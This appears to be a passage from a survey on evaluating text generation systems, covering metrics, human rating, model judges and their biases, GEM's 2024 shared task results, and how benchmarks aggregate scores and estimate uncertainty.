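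chrF and BERTScore handled other kinds of damage to the reference better. Their scores almost always fell when the reference contained typing errors or was replaced with a neighbouring sentence. Metrics trained on human ratings were more robust overall, but they often gave nearly full credit when the reference was in the wrong language, probably because their multilingual models matched the meaning across languages.

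How people produce a reference also matters. *LocQE* (Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) used commercial English-German data in which a machine translated a text, a language model revised the translation, and a person corrected it. With the person's final version as the reference, word-overlap metrics agreed with human ratings much better than in earlier research.

A reference made by correcting one of the outputs under test differs from that output only where an editor chose to change it. A translation written from scratch would also differ in many places where the output had no error. The advantage of the corrected reference may not extend to an unrelated system, since a good translation from that system would still differ from the corrected text for harmless reasons.

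### Where researchers still use these metrics

Kim and colleagues report that chrF and BERTScore are both still widely used to compare translation systems, even though newer metrics overtook them in WMT's evaluations. They take little compute, and anyone with the same outputs, references and software settings gets the same result. This makes them useful during development, when a team may test hundreds of versions of one system and needs to notice quickly if something has broken. They are also an option where no learned metric or model judge has proved reliable, as in many of GEMv2's less common languages.

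Reference-based scores work best when the input leaves little choice about what to say, the references are good, and the systems differ clearly in quality. Translation and short data-to-text tasks often meet the first condition. For summaries, ROUGE can detect a system that has missed the subject of an article, but a small lead in ROUGE is weak evidence that one good summariser is better than another. A score on a single output calls for even more caution, as the restaurant example shows. For stories and open-ended chat, a few references can't represent the range of good answers.

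Translation developers have started to rely on other methods for their main results. Tencent's team says existing learned metrics struggle to distinguish between strong models, and uses two models as judges instead. WMT no longer requires human references. For its 2026 task, it supplied references for only some language pairs, and labelled each reference as written by a person, corrected by a person or generated automatically (WMT, 2026).

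References remain useful even when teams no longer score text by counting shared words. When *Hy-MT3* compares models on standard translation tests, both of its judges receive the reference and the output. A judge can use the reference to check a name or a price without requiring the same wording, but an error in the reference can still lead to a wrong judgment.

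## Scoring text with human raters and model judges

Human raters and model judges can avoid the problems with references by comparing an output directly with the input, but they make mistakes of their own.

### Running a human evaluation

The organisers of a human evaluation first decide which quality to measure. A name such as "readability" could mean that a text uses simple words, that it has no grammatical errors, or that its sentences follow each other smoothly. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations from the field's specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. Grouping these by what the raters had apparently judged left only 71 distinct qualities. In 279 of the 478 cases the paper did not define the quality, and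 in 311 it did not include the question that raters answered.

Even the figure of 71 is uncertain. In a trial on ten other papers, nine of the researchers classified the qualities independently, and their agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the low agreement partly to unclear papers. If specialists can't tell what the raters were judging, other readers are unlikely to be able to compare the results.

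The next step is to write guidelines for the raters. Suppose a system describes the Harbour Café, a cheap Italian restaurant on the riverside, as "a friendly Italian place by the river". It has left out the price and invented the friendliness. If the organisers ask for one "accuracy" score, one rater may penalise both errors and another only the invention. Asking about omissions and additions separately solves this. The guidelines also need to cover borderline cases, such as whether "with river views" counts as an addition.

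Raters can score one output at a time, as in 207 of the 478 evaluations, or compare outputs, as in 72. Comparison helps when two texts are close in quality, but it takes more work. Comparing every pair of outputs from seven systems takes 21 decisions per input, instead of seven ratings.

Organisers then choose the raters. Crowdworkers, hired online for short tasks, are quick to recruit but need training and testing. In RetroEval's *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026), Ehud Reiter warns that some now cheat by having a language model do the rating. He reports that more evaluations now have knowledgeable people mark specific errors in a text instead of scoring it.

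The sample of outputs should cover easy and hard inputs, and raters should not know which system wrote which text. At least two people need to rate some of the same texts so that the organisers can measure agreement. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a seven-point scale, researchers often square the difference, so ratings of 6 and 7 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 4 and 7 count as 9. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance predicts. Raters who share a misunderstanding can still get a high alpha.

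Finally, the organisers report how they ran the evaluation. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for this, with mostly multiple-choice questions so that readers can compare experiments. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, offer a scheme for classifying the qualities being rated, for instance by whether a rater needs to see the input.

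Organisers must also decide whether to turn the ratings into a ranking. GENIE, a project from around the time of GEM's launch, is a "leader-board for human-in-the-loop evaluation of text generation", according to its full title as cited in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). GEM's founders wanted a more detailed account of each system's strengths and weaknesses, and GEM's largest human evaluation of data-to-text shows that a single score would hide some of them.

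### GEM's 2024 shared task

In a shared task, several teams run their systems on the same inputs and the organisers evaluate the results. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) say they wanted inputs that no language model could have seen in training. A model trained on text about Barack Obama can give his year of birth from memory, so a correct sentence doesn't prove that it used the input.

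The organisers therefore made three versions of each input, which was a set of facts:

- **Factual:** Barack Obama, birth year, 1961
- **Counterfactual:** Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961
- **Fictional:** Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397

The system must put the information it is given into words, even when that information is false. Half of the test sets came from WebNLG, whose 2020 test data had been online for more than three years. The other half used new sets of facts about people, taken from Wikidata. Mille and colleagues supplied no training data.

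About 40 teams registered and nine submitted outputs, but one withdrew. Seven of the remaining eight took part in data-to-text:

| System | How it produced English text |
|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompted Mixtral, with Command-R as a fallback, using worked examples with similar kinds of facts |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Split the facts into small groups, described each with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, then merged the sentences |
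| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
| RDFpyrealb | Hand-written rules only |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that GPT-4 had generated |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Hand-written rules, then a small T5 model to improve the wording |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Ordered the facts with Flan-T5, then prompted GPT-4 (WebNLG inputs only) |

#### How people and models rated the outputs

The organisers sampled 180 inputs from each of the six test sets, 30 for each input length from two to seven facts. Raters scored every output from 1 to 7 on four qualities: no omissions, no additions, grammaticality and fluency.

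Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, screened crowdworkers by asking them to rate five texts, four of which contained deliberate errors. 15% of the English candidates and 22% of the Spanish ones passed. They also removed workers who agreed too little with the others. For English, agreement among the raters was 0.64 on omissions and 0.67 on additions, but 0.47 on grammaticality and 0.43 on fluency. These figures would probably have been lower without the filtering.

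Four language models rated the same outputs using the same instructions: o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of Llama 70B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Sedoc and colleagues averaged the models' scores. All four models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how the best current judges perform.

#### The automatic results

The first results, published in 2024, came from reference-based metrics and depended heavily on who had written the references. On the 180 factual WebNLG inputs, DCU-NLG-PBN had the best BLEU score (32.5) and SaarLST the worst (25.6) when each output was compared with one of WebNLG's original references. When the same outputs were compared with new references from crowdworkers, SaarLST rose to fourth (29.7) and DCU-NLG-PBN fell to fifth (29.1).

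Five of the six systems that attempted the new Wikidata inputs got higher BLEU scores on counterfactual facts than on true ones. DCU-NLG-PBN, for instance, scored 24.0 on true facts and 30.3 on counterfactual ones. Human raters later scored its counterfactual texts lower than its factual ones on all four qualities. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the references for one or both of those test sets.

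#### The English results

These are the average human scores over all six English test sets, with the model judges' averages in brackets. DCU-ADAPT-modPB is missing because it covered only half of them.

| System | No omissions | No additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 (6.85) | 5.66 (6.80) | 6.04 (6.97) | 5.98 (6.95) |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 (6.57) | 5.60 (6.83) | 5.85 (6.92) | 5.78 (6.87) |
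| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 (6.56) | 5.31 (6.74) | 5.79 (6.95) | 5.75 (6.93) |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 (6.78) | 5.24 (6.73) | 4.44 (5.88) | 4.60 (5.85) |
| OSU CompLing | 4.73 (6.19) | 4.56 (6.60) | 5.15 (6.75) | 5.23 (6.82) |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 (5.46) | 4.31 (5.92) | 5.09 (6.75) | 5.07 (6.61) |

RDFpyrealb and OSU CompLing show why separate scores are useful. Their averages over the four columns of human ratings are almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.92. But RDFpyrealb conveys the facts much more completely and OSU CompLing writes better sentences, so a hospital and a travel website might reasonably choose different systems.

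The GPT-4 system's scores were similarly uneven. On the WebNLG inputs, it ranked first for additions, grammaticality and fluency but fifth of seven for omissions. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, examined the intermediate steps and found that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped facts before GPT-4 received them. They didn't count how often this happened, but they knew to look for dropped facts because omissions had a separate score.

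Counterfactual and fictional inputs lowered most scores only moderately. SaarLST's score for omissions was 5.99 on factual inputs, 5.72 on counterfactual ones and 5.95 on fictional ones. OSU CompLing's score for additions fell further, from 4.91 on factual inputs to 4.28 on fictional ones. RDFpyrealb's scores barely changed, as one would expect of a program that has no memorised facts to draw on.

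Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) point out in *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task* that even their winning system averaged only about 6 out of 7, and they call the shortfall a "reliability gap". Some of the gap is surely real, but the scale makes it hard to say how much. An average of 5.89 could mean that a few texts left out important facts, or that cautious raters often gave a 6 to texts with nothing missing. Counting the missing facts would distinguish the two.

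#### Where people and judges disagreed

The judges gave much higher scores, often the maximum of 7, but ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Sedoc and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The correlation was 0.89 for grammaticality and 0.94 for the other three qualities. With six systems, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of adjacent systems. The agreement is close, but several systems were far apart in quality and so were easy to rank.

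For individual texts, the correlation between a model judge's scores and the human raters' scores was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. The judges usually identified the better system, but they were much less reliable at detecting bad texts.

Model judges and human raters disagreed most clearly about RDFpyrealb, whose accuracy the judges tended to rank higher. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that clumsy sentences led people to give it lower marks for accuracy too. If so, the judges ranked its accuracy more correctly, and human scores are an imperfect standard for testing them.

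The organisers also included human-written texts from WebNLG in one test set. Human raters ranked them sixth of eight for omissions, behind five of the systems, while the model judges ranked them third. In earlier WebNLG evaluations, such texts usually ranked in the top group. Their writers had worked under constraints that may have made the wording less natural, and raters may have become more demanding as machine-written text improved.

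#### Spanish and Swahili

Only three systems produced Spanish, and two of them ranked in the opposite order from English. OSU CompLing, which had trained a Llama model to write Spanish directly, scored 6.07 for omissions. DCU-NLG-PBN, which wrote in English and used Google Translate, scored 5.87. The two scored nearly the same on the other three qualities, and DCU-NLG-Small came last on all four. The judges ranked the systems in almost the same order overall.

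On single Spanish texts, the model judges' scores agreed with human scores more than in English for accuracy (mostly 0.5 to 0.7), but less for grammaticality and fluency (mostly 0.3 to 0.4). Human raters gave OSU CompLing a lower grammaticality score on counterfactual inputs (6.52) than on factual ones (6.70), while the model judges gave it 6.97 on both.

The Spanish raters agreed with each other unusually well, at 0.84 for omissions and 0.72 for fluency. Sedoc and colleagues say the Spanish results may be more uniform because the raters were better qualified, since they had to know both languages, or because they used language models. If they used models, some of the agreement between human raters and model judges would be agreement between models.

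The organisers recruited 14 students at two Kenyan universities to evaluate Swahili, which has the fewest resources of the three languages. That evaluation was still under way when the English and Spanish results came out, so the task has not yet shown whether model judges work for Swahili, where they would be most useful.

### How a model judge works

A model judge can work in three main ways. The simplest is rating, as in the GEM task. The prompt contains the input, the output, a definition of the quality being rated and a scale, and the model returns a number.

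In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two outputs and the model picks the better one. This avoids the problem of a judge that gives almost everything a 7, but it shows only which output is better, and both could be bad.

The third way is to check the output against the input fact by fact. For the Harbour Café, the judge would look for the name, food, price and area, then for anything extra. Kochelka and colleagues, who tested models on true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, combined this with rating. Their judge gave a faithfulness score, a short comment and a list of the facts the text got wrong, which a person can check much more easily than a score alone.

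They scored fluency with a separate prompt that gave only the names from the facts, not the facts themselves, so that content errors would not affect the score. Human raters in the GEM task may have had trouble judging fluency separately from content.

### Known biases

Model judges have several known biases, and Kochelka and colleagues cite Zheng and others (2023) on them. The best known are preferences for longer text, for text shown in a particular position, and for text in the judge's own style.

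A judge with a length bias rates longer text higher even when the extra words add nothing. For example, it may pick "The Harbour Café, which is a restaurant that you can visit, is a cheap Italian place by the river" over "The Harbour Café is a cheap Italian place by the river". Testers can check for this bias by padding some outputs with empty phrases and seeing whether their scores rise.

In pairwise comparison, the judge tends to favor one position, choosing the first text or the second regardless of content. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the choice changes.

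A judge may also favour text that resembles its own, and Sedoc and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this. In a possible example from their own results, the judges ranked DCU-NLG-PBN higher for grammaticality and fluency than people did, perhaps because its texts resembled ones the judges had already seen. The judges did not obviously favour the GPT-4 system, though two of the four came from OpenAI, and they ranked it slightly lower for omissions than people did. Averaging judges from several companies may have diluted any favouritism.

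*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) deals with a broader version of this problem, in which a judge overrates wording to which a language model assigns a high probability. One of the judges was GPT-3.5, whose probabilities for a text were not available, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. The evidence about GPT-3.5 is therefore indirect.

### Agreement with people in 2025 and 2026

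Newer model judges agree better with human raters, but agreement still depends heavily on the model. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 outputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian themselves, and compared their faithfulness ratings with those of five judges. They used 540 of the outputs to improve the judges' prompt and held out the other 108.

| Judge | Agreement on the 540 | Agreement on the 108 | Same score as people on the 108 |
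|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The top four judges' figures are too close for 108 outputs to separate them. DeepSeek is clearly worse. The researchers had adjusted the prompt using DeepSeek, which inflated its result on the first set, and its drop on the second set shows why some human ratings should be held out from tuning.

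A model judge can also agree well with human raters overall and still have a bias that matters for a particular experiment. Kimi K3, for example, was more lenient towards true facts by 0.19 points, several times the effect the researchers were trying to measure. They found this bias because their human-rated sample included both kinds of input.

Fluency is harder to judge. Kimi's agreement with people was only 0.553, and its scores were half a point lower than theirs on average. The GEM judges' fluency scores had been too high, so testers can't correct model scores by subtracting a standard amount. The size of Kimi's error also varied by language, which makes small differences between languages unreliable.

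The choice of judge also mattered in WMT's 2026 translation results. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, a study of 20 evaluation tasks, found that agreement between model judges and human raters varies by task too. A judge that works for short factual descriptions may therefore fail on stories or medical advice.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek searched 24,291 papers on text generation for terms related to evaluation and published the results in the RetroEval volume. Each year since 2018, between 34% and 42% of papers included a human evaluation, with no clear decline since researchers began using model judges. But a substantial share of the papers that use model judges report no human validation of them.

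### Costs and choice of method

The GEM task illustrates the difference in cost. Three of its four model judges rated 11,520 English and Spanish outputs for under $60 in total: about $50 for o3-mini, $6 for Gemini and $2 for GPT-4o mini. The fourth ran on the organisers' own hardware.

Human raters read 22,673 texts, counting repeats, and earned roughly $15 an hour. The organisers expected their Swahili raters to rate about 36 texts an hour. At that speed, the English and Spanish ratings would have taken 630 hours and cost around $9,400, before platform fees and the organisers' own time. Teams submitted their outputs in April 2024, but the full results did not appear until October 2025. Mille and colleagues blame the early delays mainly on a late decision to commission new references. The organisers had originally planned to use only human evaluation, according to GEM's call for entries,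 *Shared Task* (2024).

A model judge is usually the better choice during development, when a team wants to compare dozens of versions of a system. It needs no reference and can assess meaning, which word-overlap metrics do poorly. But the team should first compare the judge's scores with human ratings for the same task, language and kind of input. By the estimate above, having two people rate 648 outputs would cost about $540.

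Human raters are a better choice than model judges for a final comparison between closely matched systems, for languages in which nobody has tested the model judge, and for qualities on which model judges agree poorly with people. Crowdworkers who pass a demanding test can rate short, everyday texts. Experts should rate texts on specialist subjects and mark individual errors, because an average score can hide a rare but serious mistake.

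Reiter gives the example of a medical system that writes good text 99.9% of the time and harmful text 0.1% of the time. A random sample of 180 outputs, the size of a GEM test set, would have an 84% chance of containing no harmful text, in which case even perfect raters would miss the problem. A model judge could search many thousands of outputs and pass suspicious ones to experts, who would also need to read some of the outputs it did not flag.

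## Combining scores into an overall result

Once every task has a score, the organisers have to decide whether and how to combine the scores into one number, called an aggregate score. GLGE averages the task scores, and BIG-bench rescales them before averaging. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) uses a type of mean that penalises weak results. GEM publishes no overall score, by design.

### GLGE: averaging twice

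Liu and colleagues calculate GLGE's overall score by averaging the metrics within each task, then averaging the eight task scores with equal weight, as GLUE does. On SQuAD 1.1, where the model writes a question, ProphetNet-large got 51.5 on ROUGE-L, 22.5 on BLEU and 26.0 on METEOR, which average to a task score of 33.3. For dialogue, they average two versions of BLEU with Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, first multiplying the Distinct values by 100 because they are tiny fractions.

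These are the task scores on GLGE-Easy for the two best models, recalculated from the published metrics. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Task | ProphetNet-large | BART-large | ProphetNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 35.5 | 35.4 | 0.1 |
| Gigaword | 32.2 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| XSum | 34.0 | 34.8 | −0.8 |
| MSNews | 36.2 | 35.7 | 0.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 0.4 |
| MSQG | 23.7 | 24.1 | −0.4 |
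| CoQA | 73.0 | 68.6 | 4.4 |
| PersonaChat | 23.6 | 24.8 | −1.2 |
| **Mean of all eight** | **36.5** | **35.8** | **0.6** |
| **Mean without CoQA** | **31.24** | **31.17** | **0.07** |

About 90% of ProphetNet's overall lead over BART comes from CoQA, a conversational question-answering task whose answers average 2.6 words. Without CoQA, the two models score almost the same. Without Gigaword too, BART leads 31.3 to 31.1. Anyone who chose ProphetNet for writing summaries because it topped the leaderboard would have been relying mostly on its performance on very short answers.

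CoQA has this much influence on the overall average because its scores vary so much. Across the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested, CoQA scores range from 15.1 to 73.0, while PersonaChat scores range only from 18.2 to 24.8. Both tasks have a weight of one eighth, but CoQA results can move the average much further. CoQA scores vary more partly because the task's only metric is a word-overlap score that can get close to 100, whereas most other tasks include a stricter metric that keeps every model's average on those tasks low.

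The factor of 100 for the Distinct scores is just as arbitrary. If ProphetNet doubled its Distinct-2 score from 7.5 to 15.0, a big improvement in variety, its overall score would rise by 0.23. Gaining 1.9 points on CoQA would raise the overall score by the same amount.

On GLGE-Medium, which has half the training data, ProphetNet leads BART 35.5 to 35.3, but BART leads if CoQA is left out. BART's lead on GLGE-Hard, 31.0 to 30.5, is more robust because BART is ahead on six of the eight tasks and stays ahead overall if any single task is removed.

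### BIG-bench: rescaling between two anchors

BIG-bench's tasks differ in how much a model can score by guessing. A raw score of 50% is worthless on a yes-or-no task and may be impressive on one that requires a written answer. The organisers therefore rescale each task before averaging. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula, which on a scale of 100 is:

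Rescaled score = 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low)

The organisers set the "low" and "high" anchors for each task. Suppose a four-option task has a low anchor of 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a high anchor of 100%. A model that gets 40% has a rescaled score of 100 × (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20, and one that gets 10% has a rescaled score of −20.

*PoETa v2* (2025), a Portuguese benchmark that uses the same kind of formula, gives a reason for rescaling. A model that guesses will get about 25% on a four-option task and about 0% on an open-ended one, so its raw average is 12.5% even though it has shown no ability. Rescaling brings that average to zero.

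Rescaling also changes how much each task counts. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 1 point to the rescaled score on an open-ended task, 1.33 on a four-option task and 2 on a two-option task. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made this point when it began rescaling scores on its public leaderboard in 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, rescaling also changed which tests looked hardest. Before rescaling, GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, had seemed easier than MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, because models could get a fair number of GPQA questions right by guessing.

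In Hugging Face's own example, the ranking depends on how the benchmark treats scores below chance. Model A gets 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B gets 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25, and Hugging Face concludes that rescaling puts B ahead. But the formula turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, so A still leads, 2 to −5. B leads, 5 to 2, only if the benchmark counts scores below chance as zero.

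Counting below-chance scores as zero makes sense on a short two-choice test, where a score of 40% may be bad luck. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck would hardly ever produce a score that low, so the model is probably making a systematic error, such as misreading the answer format.

#### Choosing the anchors

The high anchor can matter more than the low one. On BIG-bench's questions about Hindu mythology, where guessing gives 25%, the best model's 76% becomes a score of 68 if the high anchor is 100%, so the model appears to have some way to go. If the high anchor is the average rater's 61%, the score becomes 142, and the model appears far better than people.

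Even the chance level can be wrong. Hugging Face set the low anchor for MMLU-Pro at 10%, assuming that every question has ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a user, ekurtic, pointed out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options, and the leaderboard's staff agreed. Guessing would therefore yield between 10% and 14%, which gives a guessing model a normalized score slightly above zero.

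A more serious problem arises when the anchors are close together. If the low anchor is 80.0 and the high anchor is 80.5, a model that reaches 82.0 gets a rescaled score of 400, which would add 40 points to an average over ten tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents adjust the settings of machine learning programs, prevents this by limiting each task's score to between −1 and 1, where 1 means reaching the high anchor. But an agent then gets no credit for going beyond that anchor. The benchmark also reports the proportion of tasks on which the agent improved on the starting point, which no single task can dominate.

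### BBEH: a mean that penalises weak tasks

In an ordinary average, a strong result on one task makes up for a weak result on another. Kazemi and colleagues wanted BBEH to reward models that reason well across all its tasks, so they chose the harmonic mean. For n tasks with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18%. Raising the better score to 100% would leave the harmonic mean at about 18%, while raising the worse score to 20% would lift it to about 33%.

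The harmonic mean is undefined if a model scores zero on any task, because the formula divides by each score. As any one score approaches zero, so does the mean, however well the model does on other tasks. BBEH therefore adds a small amount to every score before taking the mean. With one percentage point added, for example, scores of 90 and 0 become 91 and 1, and their harmonic mean is about 2. With five points added, it would be 9.5, so the result for a model with some zeros depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. The harmonic mean also doesn't work well with BIG-bench's rescaling, which can produce negative scores.

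Kazemi and colleagues report both a harmonic mean (44.8%) and an ordinary average (54.2%) for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best reasoning model they tested. The two figures would be almost equal if the model had done about equally well on every task, so the gap of more than nine points shows that its results were uneven. Anyone comparing a newer model with o3-mini needs to check which kind of mean the newer model's developer used. A new model with an ordinary average of 50% would appear to beat o3-mini's 44.8%, but it would be behind o3-mini's ordinary average of 54.2%.

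The harmonic mean is the better summary for a system that must handle any task it is given, such as a general assistant. It is less suitable for someone who will use the model on only one kind of problem, because it gives extra weight to low scores, even on tasks irrelevant to that person.

### GEM: no overall score

Gehrmann and colleagues decided against a leaderboard because measures of text quality sometimes contradict each other. In their example, a reader of a leaderboard concludes that "System Foo performs the best." They would prefer a more specific conclusion, such as that Foo improves scores on one type of metric for inputs that test a particular skill and does about as well as before on most other metrics.

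Averaging GEM's scores also poses practical problems. The metrics use different scales, with BLEU running up to 100, BERTScore up to about 1, and BLEURT often below zero. A plain average of the three would be close to BLEU divided by three. Teams with limited computing power may submit outputs for only some of the datasets, so a team could raise its average by skipping the hard ones.

GEM instead offers an interactive chart called a parallel-coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each metric, set side by side. Each line represents one system's results on one dataset and crosses each axis at the system's score on that metric. Users can choose which datasets, systems and metrics to show. They can also mark a range on one axis, such as high BLEURT scores, and the chart highlights every line that passes through it.

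In Gehrmann and colleagues' example, the highlighted line shows T5's results on ToTTo, the table description dataset. It is higher than the other lines on measures of variety and lower on metrics that compare the output with references. This pattern would be harder to see in a table with dozens of columns. T5 was the only system with results on ToTTo, so the chart can't show whether the pattern comes from the system or the dataset.

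The display works well for a developer who wants to know what to fix, but it is less helpful for someone who has to choose between models. Suppose a tourist board has to choose between T5 and the LSTM for writing restaurant descriptions, and BLEU and BLEURT rank the two differently. The chart would show the difference, but the board would still have to decide which metric to trust, probably with less knowledge of metrics than GEM's organisers have.

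Without an overall score, every reader who chooses between systems has to weight the measures themselves, and a reader who wants a particular answer can pick the metric that gives it. But the filters let readers choose sensibly, by ruling out every system below an acceptable level on the essential measures and comparing only those that remain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: one ability from many tests

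Unlike GEM, the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an overall result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into this single scale of general capability, according to its *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

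An ordinary average is fair only if every model takes the same tests. The index avoids this requirement by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the observed scores. Benchmarks can be compared through the models that have taken several of them. If most models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder.

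Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI are therefore evidence of the same level of capability. If one model had taken only WeirdML and another only ARC-AGI, comparing their raw scores would wrongly make the second model look better. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling, because scores near the ends of the range are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

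The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a value means nothing on its own. A model's value can also shift slightly when new benchmarks or models enter the data, even if nobody retests it.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the intervals on such a scale come from the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150 only in theory. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason not to read too much into equal steps on the scale, but it matters less for ranking two models that are far apart.

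A specialised model can get a low overall value despite being very good at its speciality, so Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields, where a model might have a value of 160 for mathematics but 155 overall. The index only uses benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rank models by how often people prefer their outputs. Those tests are among the most natural ways to evaluate open-ended writing, so the index is a doubtful guide to how well a model writes.

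The index is most useful for following progress over several years, when older benchmarks have become too easy and few models have scores on both the old and new ones. GEM's display would not work for this. But a reader choosing a system to write restaurant descriptions would learn more from GEM's separate scores, if the candidates are among the systems tested. Whether a single general ability exists for the index to measure is a separate statistical question.

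### How certain is a ranking?

An aggregate score is an estimate, because a different sample of test questions would have given a slightly different result. Longjohn and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate this variation. For a task with 200 questions, a program draws 200 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It does this for every task and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

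The best way to compare two models is to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores, because two separate 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

Longjohn and colleagues give an example with invented results for two models on three tasks:

| | Task 1 (200 questions) | Task 2 (10,000 questions) | Task 3 (20,000 questions) | Average over tasks |
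|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 correct | 5,000 correct | 10,000 correct | 50.0% |
| Model B | 115 correct | 5,000 correct | 10,000 correct | 52.5% |

B leads by 2.5 points, but the interval runs from B leading by 5.9 points to A leading by about 1, so the test doesn't show which is better. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the first task, which has fewer than 1% of the questions but a third of the weight. If every question counted equally, B's lead would shrink to 0.05 points. BIG-bench has the same problem on a larger scale, because its average gives tasks with a few dozen questions as much weight as tasks with thousands.

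Longjohn and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model as an alternative, since it can combine the results with prior knowledge and make results on small tasks less erratic. In their example, B is slightly better than A, and the Bayesian interval correctly puts it ahead by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the analysis began with the assumption that B was better. The prior knowledge they supplied was equivalent to about 4,000 earlier questions per task, on which A had scored 50% and B 52.5%. Such information helps when it comes from real earlier tests, but readers need to know its source.

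Epoch AI also uses a Bayesian method, and reports a 90% interval for each model on its index except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values define the scale. The intervals therefore describe a model's position relative to those two. For single benchmarks, Epoch AI runs most models several times because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Its charts show a range of one standard error above and below the score, which is narrower than a 95% interval and will miss the true value about a third of the time.

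#### When the ranking depends on the tasks

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of tasks. CoQA has more than 4,000 test questions, so ProphetNet's 4.4-point lead on it is unlikely to be luck, and a bootstrap might well show a clear overall lead on GLGE-Easy. But that overall lead would almost disappear if the ten experts had voted for a different question-answering dataset or for none. A narrow interval means that the result would probably hold for new questions of the same kinds, but not necessarily for other kinds of writing.

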